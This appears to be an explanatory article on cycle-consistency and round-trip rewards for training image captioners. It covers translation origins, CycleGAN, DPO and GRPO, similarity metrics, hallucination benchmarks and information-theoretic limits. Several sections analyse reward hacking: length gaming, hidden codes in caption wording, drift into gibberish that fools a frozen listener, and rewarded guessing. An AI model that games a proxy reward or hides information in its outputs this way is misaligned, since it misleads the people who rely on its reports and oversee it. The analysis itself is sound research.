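# Round-trip and cycle-consistency training for grounding vision-language models, and its limits

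## What is a round-trip objective, and what is it meant to correct?

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and writes text, such as a caption for a photograph or an answer to a question about a chart. Round-trip training, or cycle-consistency training, is a family of methods that improve these models without human labels. A second program tries to recover the original input from the model's output, and the training procedure scores the model by how closely the recovered input matches the original. For a caption, an image generator draws a picture from the words alone, and the training procedure compares that picture with the photograph.

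A round-trip objective is meant to correct two faults in a model's image descriptions, ungrounded statements and omissions. For example, a model might describe a photograph of a dog under a yellow umbrella on a beach, with a rope on the right and a few people in the background, as "A brown dog lies near the water under a yellow umbrella." The photograph shows no water, so "near the water" is an ungrounded statement, a claim that the image does not support, which the literature usually calls a hallucination. The caption also omits the rope and the people. (The example is adapted from one used to instruct an AI judge in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* by Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023.) Correcting one fault can easily worsen the other, because a model can make fewer false claims by leaving more out, while describing more gives it more chances to be wrong.

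Sun and colleagues traced hallucination to two features of how developers then trained these models. First, much of the training text came from a language model that had received only captions and object positions, not the images themselves, and some of what it wrote did not match the pictures. Second, the models learned to imitate human annotators, who cannot know what a model can make out in an image. A model that learns to copy their answers therefore also learns to guess at details it cannot perceive. Omissions arise because the large collections of web images used in early training mostly have short or noisy captions.

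One remedy is to train the model on human preferences. Sun and colleagues paid about $3,000 for 10,000 human comparisons between pairs of answers, trained a reward model to predict which answer people would prefer, and then trained the vision-language model to score well with the reward model. In their early experiments, the reward model was too weak to catch many hallucinations, and the vision-language model gained reward by writing longer answers. The hallucination score improved only after they gave the reward model human-written captions and penalised length. A round trip needs neither the comparisons nor the captions, because it uses the original image as the reference for scoring.

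### The score and its two directions

In the notation of Krestenitis, Tzelepis and colleagues (2026), in *CycleCap*, a recent method for training captioners, the forward model $F$ maps an image $x$ to a caption $y = F(x)$. The return model $G$ maps the caption back to an image, $x' = G(y)$. The round-trip score is

$$R = \mathrm{Sim}(x, G(F(x))),$$

where Sim is a similarity metric, a function that takes two images and returns a number. In the beach example, a generator that follows the faulty caption will paint in some sea and leave out the rope and the people. A caption that mentions the rope and says nothing of water should produce a picture closer to the photograph and so earn a higher score.

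The formula compares the original photograph with the image the return model generates from the caption. It doesn't compare the caption with the photograph directly, so the caption affects the score only through how the return model uses its words. Many different images fit any one caption, so even a faultless caption will rarely reproduce the photograph and earn a perfect score. Training can still use the difference between scores, which indicates whether one caption leads to a closer image than another.

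The loop can also start from text. An image generator $G$ turns a prompt $y$ into an image, a captioner $F$ describes the image, and a text metric compares the description with the prompt, giving the score $\mathrm{Sim}(y, F(G(y)))$. The generator is now the forward model, which is being judged, and the captioner is the return model. *Curriculum Direct Preference Optimization for Diffusion and Consistency Models* (2024) used this loop to grade generated images. The vision-language model LLaVA captioned each image, and Sentence-BERT, which turns sentences into vectors, measured how close the caption was to the prompt. The return step can also be done by a localizer, which searches an image for the region that a phrase describes, or by a renderer, which runs code that a model wrote to reproduce a chart.

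### Origins in translation

Human translators have long checked a text by translating it back into the original language. In *Improving Neural Machine Translation Models with Monolingual Data*, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) used the same reversal to create training data. They took sentences that existed only in the target language, machine-translated them into the source language, and added the resulting pairs to the human-translated ones. This improved translation between English and German by 2.8 to 3.7 points of BLEU, a score for overlap with human reference translations. The technique, called back-translation, produces extra training pairs but doesn't check whether a sentence keeps its meaning when translated into another language and back.

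Xia, He and colleagues (2016), in *Dual Learning for Machine Translation*, added the grading. They described it as a game between two agents who each know one language. The first sends a sentence $s$ through a translation model; the second receives the translation $s_{mid}$, judges whether it reads naturally, and sends it back through a translation model for the opposite direction. The reward for the translation is

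$$r = \alpha\, LM_B(s_{mid}) + (1-\alpha)\log P(s \mid s_{mid}; \Theta_{BA}).$$

The first term is a language model's score for how natural the translation is as a sentence of language B. The second is the log-probability that the return translator, with parameters $\Theta_{BA}$, assigns to the original sentence. Xia and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.005, which put nearly all the weight on the second term, and they updated both translators after each round.

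Xia and colleagues tested the method on English and French. A standard system trained on 12 million human-translated pairs scored 27.49 BLEU from French to English, and the same system trained on a tenth of the pairs scored 22.27. Dual learning, which also used untranslated news text, raised the second score to 27.50. The result is striking, but the translation models had already been trained on more than a million human-translated pairs, and they continued to receive such pairs for part of the training. Xia and colleagues also note that the second agent never sees the original sentence, so it can check whether the translation is fluent but not whether it is correct.

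*Dual Learning* (2020) derived conditions under which the two-way procedure outperforms both of the translators it starts from, and its experiments showed improvement even when reconstruction was far from perfect. The method has also been used for tasks with no second language. In *CYCLE-INSTRUCT* (2025), a question generator and an answer generator train each other on raw text, each reconstructing passages from the other's output.

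### CycleGAN

Image researchers had long used such checks too. For decades, programs that follow objects through a video had compared forward tracks with backward ones, and a few neural networks had already trained on a cycle-consistency loss. *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Park and colleagues, 2017) drew on this work and on methods related to dual learning in language translation. It introduced CycleGAN, a system that converts images from one collection into the style of another, such as horses into zebras or photographs into Monets. Many earlier systems learned such conversions from matched pairs, which don't exist for horses and zebras.

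CycleGAN trains two converters and two discriminators. A discriminator is a network that learns to tell real members of a collection from converted ones. Zhu and colleagues call the outward converter $G$ and the return converter $F$; with the letters exchanged to agree with the captioning papers, the adversarial loss for the outward direction is

$$\mathcal{L}_{GAN}(F, D_Y) = \mathbb{E}_{y}[\log D_Y(y)] + \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log(1 - D_Y(F(x)))].$$

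The discriminator $D_Y$ tries to raise this quantity and the converter $F$ tries to lower it, which $F$ can do only by producing images that pass for real zebras. That leaves a great deal open. A converter could send each horse photograph to some unrelated zebra photograph, and as long as the outputs as a group resembled the zebra collection the discriminator would have nothing to object to. The other part of the objective closes this gap:

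$$\mathcal{L}_{cyc}(F,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\lVert G(F(x)) - x\rVert_1 + \mathbb{E}_{y}\,\lVert F(G(y)) - y\rVert_1,$$

where the double bars stand for the sum of absolute pixel differences. The full objective adds the adversarial losses for both directions to $\lambda$ times the cycle loss, and Zhu and colleagues used $\lambda = 10$. It should now be clear why the method needs no pairs. The adversarial terms compare a batch of outputs with a collection, and the cycle term compares an image with its own reconstruction. At no point does the objective ask which zebra belongs to which horse.

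Neither the cycle loss nor the adversarial loss is enough alone. Zhu and colleagues tested them on turning street photographs into maps of labelled regions (road, car, tree and so on), measuring how well the predicted regions overlapped with the true ones, averaged over classes. The cycle loss alone gave 0.02. The adversarial loss alone gave 0.07, and the network produced the same label map for every photograph. Together they gave 0.16. A system trained on real pairs reached 0.32, so the combined losses still missed much of what can be learned from pairs.

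Some of the missing part may be impossible to recover, even in principle. Zhu and colleagues found that CycleGAN sometimes swapped the labels for tree and building. Such a swap can survive the round trip because the return network can learn to undo it, and they suggested that only some form of outside labelling would resolve the ambiguity. They also noticed that reconstructions stayed close to the originals even when the intermediate image was a street map, which has room for far less detail than an aerial photograph. This raises the possibility that the output contains a hidden code, information that the return model can use but a person would not see.

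### From a score to a trained model

A round-trip score can be used in training in three ways. CycleGAN used the most direct one, differentiating through the loop. Its intermediate output is an image made of continuous values, so a small change in any pixel changes the reconstruction slightly, and the gradient gives the direction in which to adjust every weight in both networks. This is harder with captions because words are discrete, and a word can't be changed by a small amount to compute a derivative. Xia and colleagues had the same problem with sentences and used reinforcement learning, which needs only the score of a finished output. Current work on captioners mostly uses the other two methods, preference pairs and rewards.

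The round-trip score can be used to rank captions. In *Cycle Consistency as Reward* (2025), Bahng, Chan and colleagues collected captions of the same image from several models and had a generator redraw the image from each caption. In each pair of captions, they marked the one whose redrawing was closer to the original as preferred. A model can be trained on these preference pairs without reinforcement learning by using direct preference optimization (DPO), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced for language models.

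The derivation is short. Write $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ for the probability that the model in training assigns to caption $y$ given image $x$, and $\pi_{ref}$ for a frozen copy from before training. Suppose some reward $r(x,y)$ measures the quality of captions, and we want the model that earns the most reward minus a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for straying from the copy. That model has a known form, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out:

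$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{ref}(y|x)\exp\left(\tfrac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\right).$$

Here $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y|x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The standard model of pairwise choice holds that the preferred caption $y_w$ beats the rejected caption $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. In the subtraction the awkward term $Z(x)$ cancels, and what remains is a loss with no separate reward in it:

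$$\mathcal{L}_{DPO} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_w|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_l|x)}\right)\right].$$

The DPO loss trains the model to raise the probability of the preferred caption, relative to its starting value, by more than it raises that of the rejected one. The loss doesn't depend on how much the two captions' round-trip scores differed. DPO therefore treats a pair whose redrawings were nearly equal in quality the same as a pair in which one caption was excellent and the other nonsense, unless pairs with close scores are filtered out of the dataset.

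Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) uses reward values directly, and it uses captions that the model writes during training. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it for mathematical reasoning. Reinforcement learning generally needs a baseline, which is an estimate of the expected reward, and the older algorithm PPO trains a second large network to supply it. GRPO samples several outputs for the same input and uses their average reward as the baseline. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that this saves the memory the second network would occupy. It adds that practitioners often draw far more samples per input than with other methods, because GRPO compares each output only with the others in its group.

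Krestenitis and colleagues apply it to captions as follows. For each image the model writes $n$ captions, and a frozen return model, one whose weights stay fixed throughout, redraws the image from each. Every caption $y_i$ gets a score $R_i$ and then an advantage

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{s_R},$$

where $\bar{R}$ and $s_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in the group. With four captions scoring 0.60, 0.65, 0.70 and 0.85, the mean is 0.70 and the advantages come to about −1.1, −0.5, 0 and 1.6. Training then minimises

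$$\mathcal{L}_{GRPO} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)\right] + \beta D_{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\Vert\, \pi_{ref}).$$

The ratio $\rho_i$ is the caption's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the version that wrote it. Training makes captions with positive advantage more likely and those with negative advantage less likely. Clipping removes the incentive to move the ratio further once it has changed by a fraction $\varepsilon$ in the favoured direction, which keeps single steps small. The last term keeps the model near its starting point by penalising divergence between their probability distributions. Some formulations differ. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), for instance, computes the ratio for each token (a word or piece of a word) and drops the divergence term.

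The advantage depends only on how a caption scores relative to the others in its group. If every caption in the group puts the dog near the water, the mistake lowers all the scores about equally, and the model gets little or no signal to stop making it. The formula also divides by the standard deviation, so a group with almost identical scores gets advantages as large as a group with widely different ones. When these small differences come from chance in the image generator, the model is being trained on noise.

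### What the similarity metrics compare

All three routes depend on what the similarity metric counts as similar. CycleGAN compared pixels, which would not work for images redrawn from captions, because a new picture of the same beach matches the original at almost no pixels. Captioning work mostly uses three metrics that compare the internal activations of neural networks.

LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) comes from *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018), which showed that such activations agree with human judgements of similarity much better than the older formulas did. To compute it, one passes both images through an image classifier and records the activations at several layers. *Optical Flow for Video Super-Resolution* (2022) sets out the calculation that follows. For an original image $x$ and a redrawing $x'$, it amounts to

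$$d(x,x') = \sum_{l}\frac{1}{N_l}\sum_{i=1}^{N_l}\big\lVert w_l \odot (a_{l,i} - a'_{l,i})\big\rVert^2.$$

Here $a_{l,i}$ and $a'_{l,i}$ are the activations of the two images at layer $l$ and position $i$, and $w_l$ holds the learned weights that multiply each channel of that layer. The formula averages over the $N_l$ positions in a layer and sums over layers. LPIPS is a distance, so lower means more alike. It compares the images position by position, so a redrawing with the right objects in slightly different places will score badly, even though almost no caption specifies positions that exactly.

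CLIP similarity is at the opposite extreme. CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions, turns each image into a single vector. The similarity of two images is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, so it does not explicitly compare positions within the images. Voxel51's *Teaching Androids to Dream of Sheep*, a company blog post, notes that CLIP's training favours high-level content over fine visual detail.

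Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023) designed *DreamSim* to fall between the two. They generated sets of three synthetic images, asked people which of two images looked more like the third, and trained a metric to agree with the answers. The sets varied in pose, perspective, colour and number of items, among other things. According to *Learning New Dimensions of Human Visual Similarity using Synthetic Data*, MIT's repository copy of the work, the metric depends heavily on foreground objects and semantic content and also responds to colour and layout. Krestenitis and colleagues use it as their main reward. For the beach photograph, an error about the dog therefore probably lowers a caption's reward more than an error about the rope.

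### How MMHal-Bench scores hallucination

A higher round-trip score does not by itself show that a model has become more truthful, so researchers also test their models on separate benchmarks. One recurring choice is MMHal-Bench, which Sun and colleagues built in 2023. It has 96 images with one question each, covering eight question types and twelve kinds of object. Some questions ask for a count or a colour, while others ask about something that is not there, such as whether the jam on a slice of bread is strawberry when the bread has no jam. Sun and colleagues deliberately made the set hard by picking questions on which a particular version of LLaVA hallucinated.

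An AI judge grades each answer from 0 to 6. Answers with a hallucination get 0 to 2 and answers without one get 3 to 6, depending on how informative they are. The original judge was GPT-4. Its public interface accepted only text at the time, so it worked from a list of the objects in the image and a human-written answer. On the answers of two models, the judge agreed with people about whether a hallucination was present 94% of the time.

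The scale treats the two faults unequally. The judge's instructions allow omissions, and Sun and colleagues warned that short or evasive answers can score well. The average also mixes truthfulness with informativeness. When Sun and colleagues trained their smaller model on human preferences, its average rose from 1.76 to 2.05 while the share of answers with a hallucination went from 67% to 68%, so the model had become more informative but not more truthful. With only 96 questions, a gain of 0.1 in the average is fewer than ten points in total, which could come from three or four answers changing from "hallucinated" to "clean".

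## Why should recovering the input reward a truthful output, and where does the argument break?

The case for round-trip training assumes that a caption is true if it contains enough information to reproduce the image. *End-to-End Learning Using Cycle Consistency for Image-to-Caption Transformations* (Hagiwara, Mukuta and Harada, 2019) counts such a caption as faithful to the image. Information theory supports part of this argument, because a good reconstruction is evidence that the caption is informative. But it doesn't support the further inference that an informative caption is true.

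### The information bound

Let $X$ be an image picked at random from a collection and $Y$ the caption that the forward model writes for it, with $x$ and $y$ for a particular image and caption. The entropy $H(X) = -\mathbb{E}[\log p(x)]$ measures how uncertain a reader is about the image before seeing the caption. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and four equally likely images have an entropy of 2 bits, because two yes-or-no questions are enough to single one out. The conditional entropy $H(X|Y) = -\mathbb{E}[\log p(x|y)]$ measures the uncertainty that remains once the reader has the caption. Here $p(x|y)$ is the true probability that the caption $y$ came from image $x$. The mutual information is the reduction in uncertainty:

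$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X|Y) = H(X) + \mathbb{E}[\log p(x|y)].$$

Nobody can compute $p(x|y)$ for a real captioner, since it depends on what the captioner would write for every image in the world. A return model offers a substitute, its own probability $q(x|y)$ for the image given the caption. Adding and subtracting $\log q$ gives

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) + \mathbb{E}[\log q(x|y)] + \mathbb{E}_y\big[D_{KL}(p(x|y)\,\Vert\,q(x|y))\big].$$

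The last term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(p/q)$ under $p$, which measures how far the return model's reading of a caption is from the correct one. It is never negative, so dropping it leaves a lower bound that holds for any return model:

$$I(X;Y) \ge H(X) + \mathbb{E}[\log q(x|y)].$$

*On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) credits the bound to Barber and Agakov (2003). It is exact when $q$ equals the true $p(x|y)$. The entropy $H(X)$ depends only on the image collection and training cannot change it, a point that *Escaping Local Views* (2026) uses in a proof for systems of cooperating agents. Raising $\mathbb{E}[\log q(x|y)]$, the average log-probability of recovering the original, therefore raises a guaranteed minimum on how much the captions convey about the images. *ALICE* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017) proves the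 same inequality in an equivalent form, with the cycle loss $-\mathbb{E}[\log q(x|y)]$ as an upper bound on the conditional entropy $H(X|Y)$.

The derivation never uses the meaning of $y$. It would hold just as well if the captions were serial numbers.

### When a similarity score can replace the log-probability

Current captioning methods use a similarity score instead of $\log q$. The two rank captions identically in one simple case, where the score is negative squared pixel error and the return model produces a single redrawing $G(y)$ and models the original image $x$ as that redrawing plus Gaussian noise of fixed standard deviation $\sigma$. Then $\log q(x|y)$ is $-\lVert x - G(y)\rVert^2/2\sigma^2$ plus a constant that is the same for every caption.

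For other metrics, Poole and colleagues give a more general construction. Take any score $f(x,y)$ for how well an image fits a caption, and turn it into a probability by weighting the images in the collection:

$$q(x|y) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{f(x,y)}}{Z(y)}, \qquad Z(y) = \mathbb{E}_{p(x)}\big[e^{f(x,y)}\big].$$

Substituting this into the bound gives

$$I(X;Y) \ge \mathbb{E}[f(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}[\log Z(y)].$$

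A similarity score can therefore stand in for $\log q$ if the training procedure subtracts $\log Z(y)$, or if $Z(y)$ is the same for every caption. $Z(y)$ is large when the image redrawn from $y$ looks fairly similar to most images in the collection. In a collection of beach photographs, a vague caption that produces a typical beach scene would have a large $Z(y)$, and subtracting $\log Z(y)$ removes the credit the caption would earn with any of them. DreamSim, LPIPS and CLIP similarity don't guarantee that $Z(y)$ is constant, and the score $\mathrm{Sim}(x, G(F(x)))$ doesn't subtract $\log Z(y)$. GRPO does subtract an average, but over different captions of one image, whereas $Z(y)$ averages over different images for one caption.

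### Four ways to caption a red cup

Suppose the collection holds four equally likely pictures: a red cup, a blue cup, a red ball and a blue ball. The table shows what each of four captioners would write for the red cup. The third adds its clause about the mother to every caption, and the fourth always swaps "red" and "blue".

| Caption for the red cup | Information about the picture | Correct recovery, return model trained with the captioner | Correct recovery, frozen return model that reads English |
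|---|---|---|---|
| "red cup" | 2 bits | 100% | 100% |
| "cup" | 1 bit | 50% | 50% |
| "red cup, a gift from her mother" | 2 bits | 100% | 100% if it ignores the clause |
| "blue cup" | 2 bits | 100% | 0% |

The caption "cup" is true, but in the column for joint training it does worse than both the unsupported caption and the false one. It doesn't specify the colour, so the return model has to pick one at random. The swapped captions specify the wrong colour, but a return model trained alongside the captioner learns that "blue" means red and recovers every picture.

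The frozen return model draws a blue cup when given "blue cup", so the swap fails completely. The captions still carry 2 bits, but the return model assigns the right picture a probability of zero, and the bound falls to minus infinity. Smaller misreadings lower the bound less. If a frozen return model draws the right picture 90% of the time for each of the four captions, the bound is $2 + \log_2 0.9$, or about 1.85 bits. So a low score can come from a poor return model as well as a poor caption.

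The clause about the mother is a different kind of fault. Extra text can never reduce the mutual information between captions and pictures, because a reader can always ignore it. An ungrounded statement therefore lowers the captioner's score only if it changes what the generator draws. The generator might add a woman beside the cup, and the score would drop. If it draws the same cup with or without the clause, both captions get the same score, and the round trip does not train the captioner to drop the clause. Which statements real generators ignore has to be measured.

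### Relabelling and the theorems on non-unique solutions

Swapping two colour words is one instance of a general symmetry. Galanti, Wolf and Benaim (2017), in *The Role of Minimal Complexity Functions in Unsupervised Learning of Semantic Mappings*, wrote it down for systems like CycleGAN, in which both directions are trained. Take a forward model $F$ and a return model $G$ whose round trip works, and let $\Pi$ be any relabelling of the outputs that can be undone. Relabel the outputs of $F$, and have the return model undo the relabelling before it starts:

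$$(G \circ \Pi^{-1}) \circ (\Pi \circ F) = G \circ F.$$

The circle means the function on the right acts first. The relabelling cancels, so the reconstruction and its score stay the same. Four pictures and four captions can be paired one-to-one in 24 ways. All 24 allow perfect recovery, but only one gives each picture the caption that describes it in English.

CycleGAN also compares its outputs as a group with real examples, which rules out some relabellings but not all. Galanti and colleagues give the example of a system that converts handbags into shoes of a similar style. It could turn every striped bag into a checkerboard shoe and every checkerboard bag into a striped shoe. The shoes would still look real, and the return model could restore each bag. Comparing them with real shoes would reveal the swap only if it changed how often each pattern appeared. Among the four equally common pictures,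 no relabelling changes how often any caption appears.

Li and colleagues analyze an even smaller case, with two equally likely items on each side. If the system only has to match the overall frequencies, the possible solutions range continuously from the correct pairing, through random assignment, to the reversed pairing. Requiring reconstruction leaves only the correct and reversed pairings. They conclude that telling these two apart requires supervision from correctly paired examples.

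*Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle homogeneous space* (Moriakov, Adler and Teuwen, 2020) shows how many solutions, right or wrong, have zero CycleGAN loss. If any exist, there are as many as there are automorphisms, which are reversible rearrangements of a collection that leave all its probabilities unchanged. This is because applying an automorphism to one zero-loss solution produces another, and any two zero-loss solutions differ by exactly one automorphism.

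Automorphisms are easy to find, since exchanging any two equally probable items gives one, and any collection that varies continuously has infinitely many. If red cups were more common than blue ones, swapping their captions would be detectable because the phrase "blue cup" would appear too often. But if red and blue balls were still equally common, their captions could still be swapped without detection.

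Moriakov and colleagues also tested whether networks learn such rearrangements in practice. They trained CycleGAN to translate a dataset of handwritten digits into itself, so the natural solution was to change nothing. Instead, the networks tended to permute the digits, for example turning 2 into 6 and 6 into 2. In a second experiment, they converted one type of brain scan into another and then flipped the results left to right. The flip raised the loss only from 0.83 to 1.01, while a standard measure of closeness to the true scan fell from 23.8 to 15.4 decibels in one direction of conversion. When they added a penalty for changing the input, the flip raised the loss much more. A captioner can't use that penalty because it requires the input and output to be the same kind of object.

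Galanti and colleagues propose that CycleGAN often works despite these results because networks find the simplest mapping that produces realistic outputs, meaning the one with the fewest layers. They illustrate this with points on a line segment that a network must map to another segment. Infinitely many mappings preserve the distribution of points, but a network with two hidden units can represent only two of them, the direct mapping and its mirror image. They also prove that the number of distinct simplest mappings is limited by the number of simple rearrangements that preserve the distribution, and they expect few such rearrangements for natural images. Moriakov and colleagues likewise suspect that the network's architecture, not the loss, usually prevents bad solutions.

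That defence is weak when the output is words. A captioner picks each word by scoring every entry in its vocabulary. Exchanging the last-layer rows that produce the scores for "red" and "blue" swaps the two words without adding a layer, so the swapped captioner is as simple as the correct one by Galanti and colleagues' measure.

Paired examples help, and sometimes very few are enough. Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues (2026) prove in *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment* that a single correctly matched pair can determine the whole mapping, provided that each input feature influences only a limited set of output features in a suitable pattern. The cup example shows why this structure matters. If any caption can stand for any picture, fixing "red cup" still leaves six ways to assign the other three captions. But if the colour word depends only on the colour and the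 object word only on the object, only four codes are possible, and the one matched pair identifies the right one.

The theorem assumes a smooth, invertible mapping between continuous spaces, so it doesn't apply directly to captions. *Image Captioning with Very Scarce Supervised Data* (2019) describes an attempt to adapt CycleGAN to images and captions. The researchers needed matched pairs there too, because they could not train the system on unpaired data alone.

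### How far a frozen return model fixes the meaning of words

Current methods mostly avoid this problem by freezing the return model. An image generator trained on human-written captions already draws red for "red". If its weights stay fixed, it can't learn to undo a relabelling, so the symmetry disappears and the captioner has to use words with the meanings the generator learned from those captions.

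This is a good reply to the colour swap. But any two texts that lead the frozen generator to the same picture get the same score, so the reward can't distinguish between them. The texts that lead to a red cup include "red cup", the version with the mother's gift, and possibly strings that no person would recognise as a description. A systematic error in the generator can also make a false caption score best. If the generator drew four cups whenever the text said three, a captioner shown three cups would score higher by writing whichever number made the generator draw three.

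Wang, White and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers*, tested what happens when a model trains against a frozen reader. In their game, a speaker describes one of three images of coloured shapes, and a listener must pick it out using only the description. This round trip recovers the choice of image without redrawing the image. Wang and colleagues first trained the listeners on correct descriptions and froze them, then trained speakers to get the right choice from one particular listener. They tested the speakers with that listener and with others they had held back.

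With a vocabulary of 15 tokens, the speakers succeeded 99% of the time with the listener used in training and 80% of the time with new ones. Speakers using the 51,000-token vocabulary of the language model GPT-2 succeeded 98% of the time with their training listener but only 37% with new ones, close to the 33% expected by chance. Only 1% of the tokens these speakers produced came from the vocabulary of shapes and colours. They still succeeded in 94% of unseen games with their training listener, so a test on new images would not have revealed the problem.

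Wang and colleagues traced the failure to overconfident listeners, which made confident choices even when the text was unlike anything in their training data. The speakers found text of this kind that produced the right choices. Averaging the choices of up to 30 separately trained listeners closed much of the gap, because the listeners' choices differed on unfamiliar text. The share of relevant tokens rose to 48%.

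The experiment probably exaggerates the danger for current captioners. Its listeners had learned from descriptions made from 15 tokens, so nearly all of the larger vocabulary was unfamiliar to them. An image generator, by contrast, has seen a wide range of text. Captioners also start out fluent, and the divergence penalty in GRPO discourages them from drifting into gibberish.

But fluency alone does not preserve meaning, since the swapped caption "blue cup" is as fluent as "red cup". *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019) studied agents that translate through an intermediate language. It found that rewarding fluent text reduced drift somewhat but did not keep the text's meaning aligned with the original. Adding a loss that tied the text to images worked better.

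*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) compared listeners trained with the speaker to fixed listeners, and also tested the speakers with human listeners. The listener had to choose between two images, so guessing would be right half the time. A speaker that invented a code with its listener scored 98% with that listener and 50% with people.

A speaker and listener trained together can develop private conventions even when every caption is true. In one set-up, the speaker could only choose among captions that people had written for the image. It once chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both images, so a human listener could not have used it to tell them apart. The listener trained with it still picked the right image, perhaps because training had made the phrase a signal for a yellow hat or a darker picture.

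Lazaridou and colleagues then trained four speakers against a fixed listener that had learned from human captions. Compared with joint training, success with people improved for three of them and fell slightly for the fourth:

| Speaker | People, after joint training | People, after training with the fixed listener | Fixed listener itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captioner tuned on the reward, with a divergence penalty | 69% | 75% | 81% |
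| Captioner trained on captions and the reward together | 71% | 68% | 80% |
| Selector that ranks captions from an unchanged captioner | 81% | 86% | 93% |
| Selector that also models how the listener will choose | 86% | 87% | 88% |

The main comparison used 400 human judgements for each speaker, so a gap of about one point means little. The gaps of 6 to 12 points between the fixed listener and people are less likely to be due to chance. A fixed listener is a reasonable guide to whether people will understand the captions, but it overstates how well they will.

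### One caption, many images

The theorems about relabelling mostly assume that inputs and correct outputs correspond one to one. But one caption fits many photographs, and one photograph has many accurate captions.

Suppose each of the four pictures comes in 1,024 versions that differ in lighting, position and background. The entropy rises from 2 bits to 12. The caption "red cup" still conveys only 2 bits, so the return model has one chance in 1,024 of drawing the right version. Li and colleagues show that perfect cycle consistency would require a deterministic mapping, which here means that each caption could belong to only one photograph. No ordinary caption is nearly that specific, so any text that gives the return model more information can always earn more reward.

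A captioner can earn some of that reward honestly by describing the lighting and the background. It can also earn some through a hidden code, by choosing among equally accurate captions. For example, if it had four ways to say "red cup", its choice of wording could signal which of four positions the cup was in, adding 2 bits of information. Each caption would be true, but a person reading it would learn nothing about the cup's position.

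Loops that start from text have the opposite difficulty. If the prompt is "a scarlet mug" and the captioner describes the resulting image as "a red cup", the meaning is nearly the same, but a word-by-word comparison would find almost no agreement. *Learning image-to-image translation using paired and unpaired training samples* (2018) makes the same point about translating a sentence into another language and back, which can preserve the meaning but change the words. It proposed replacing the exact comparison with a trained discriminator. Galanti and colleagues suggest handling a many-to-many relation by adding a random variable that selects one of the possible outputs. An image generator has such a variable, the random noise it starts from, but this noise is unrelated to the photograph and usually selects a different cup.

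Metrics such as DreamSim reduce the problem by giving less weight to details that captions rarely specify. But the round trip then rewards only information about features the metric measures. If the metric is insensitive to the pattern on a cup, a false description of the pattern does not lower the reward, even when the generator draws the pattern as described.

### Why guessing can beat silence

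Now suppose that 90% of the cups in the collection are red, the rest are blue, and the captioner cannot detect colour. It could write "cup", which is always true, or "red cup", which is false for every blue cup. The return model is frozen and interprets English correctly. When the text gives no colour, it draws a red cup 90% of the time and a blue cup 10% of the time.

If the captioner always writes "red cup", the return model always draws a red cup, and the colour is right 90% of the time. If it writes "cup", the colour is right when a red cup happens to get a red drawing or a blue cup a blue one:

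$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82.$$

The guess earns 90% and the honest caption 82%, so training on this score teaches the captioner to state a colour it cannot see.

More generally, if a share $p$ of the cups is red, guessing "red" gains $p - [p^2 + (1-p)^2] = (1-p)(2p-1)$ over leaving the colour out, which is positive whenever $p$ lies between one half and one. The advantage peaks at 12.5 percentage points when three quarters of the cups are red. With more than two colours, naming the most common colour never does worse than leaving the colour out. So the round trip rewards the same guessing that Sun and colleagues blamed on imitating human annotators.

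Preference pairs have the same effect. If one image is drawn from each caption, "red cup" wins when the original is red and the drawing from "cup" is blue, which is 9% of pairs. It loses when the original and the drawing from "cup" are both blue, which is 1% of pairs. The rest are ties. The guess therefore wins nine out of ten pairs that have a winner, so a captioner that cannot tell red cups from blue ones will learn to write "red cup".

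The guess is rewarded partly because the return model is frozen. A return model trained with the captioner would learn that "red cup" is used for all cups, and if it drew colours at their true frequencies, it would draw 10% of them blue. The guess would then also score 82%, so the captioner would gain nothing by guessing. The frozen model draws red whenever the caption contains "red", which protects against the colour swap but also lets the guess score higher.

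The information bound, by contrast, does not reward the guess, because a captioner that cannot see colour conveys nothing about it whether it guesses or leaves the colour out. Suppose the frozen model draws a red cup 99% of the time when it reads "red cup". The average of $\log_2 q$ for the colour is then about −0.68 if the captioner guesses and −0.47 if it leaves the colour out. Leaving it out scores higher because a log-probability penalises confident errors heavily, unlike a simple count of matching colours.

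The correction from Poole and colleagues also reverses the ranking in this example. If the return model always draws red for "red cup", $\log Z$ (using natural logarithms) is about 0.935 for "red cup" and 0.843 for "cup". It is higher for "red cup" because a red drawing matches most of the collection. Subtracting these values from the raw scores of 0.90 and 0.82 gives −0.035 for guessing the colour and −0.023 for leaving it out. The reward for guessing therefore comes from using a raw similarity score in place of $\log q$.

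The guess's advantage also depends on how the generator fills in what the text leaves open. If the generator always drew a red cup for "cup", both captions would score 90% and the guess would have no advantage. But a captioner that can see colour would then gain nothing by mentioning that a cup is red.

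## Can redrawing an image from its captions replace human preference labels?

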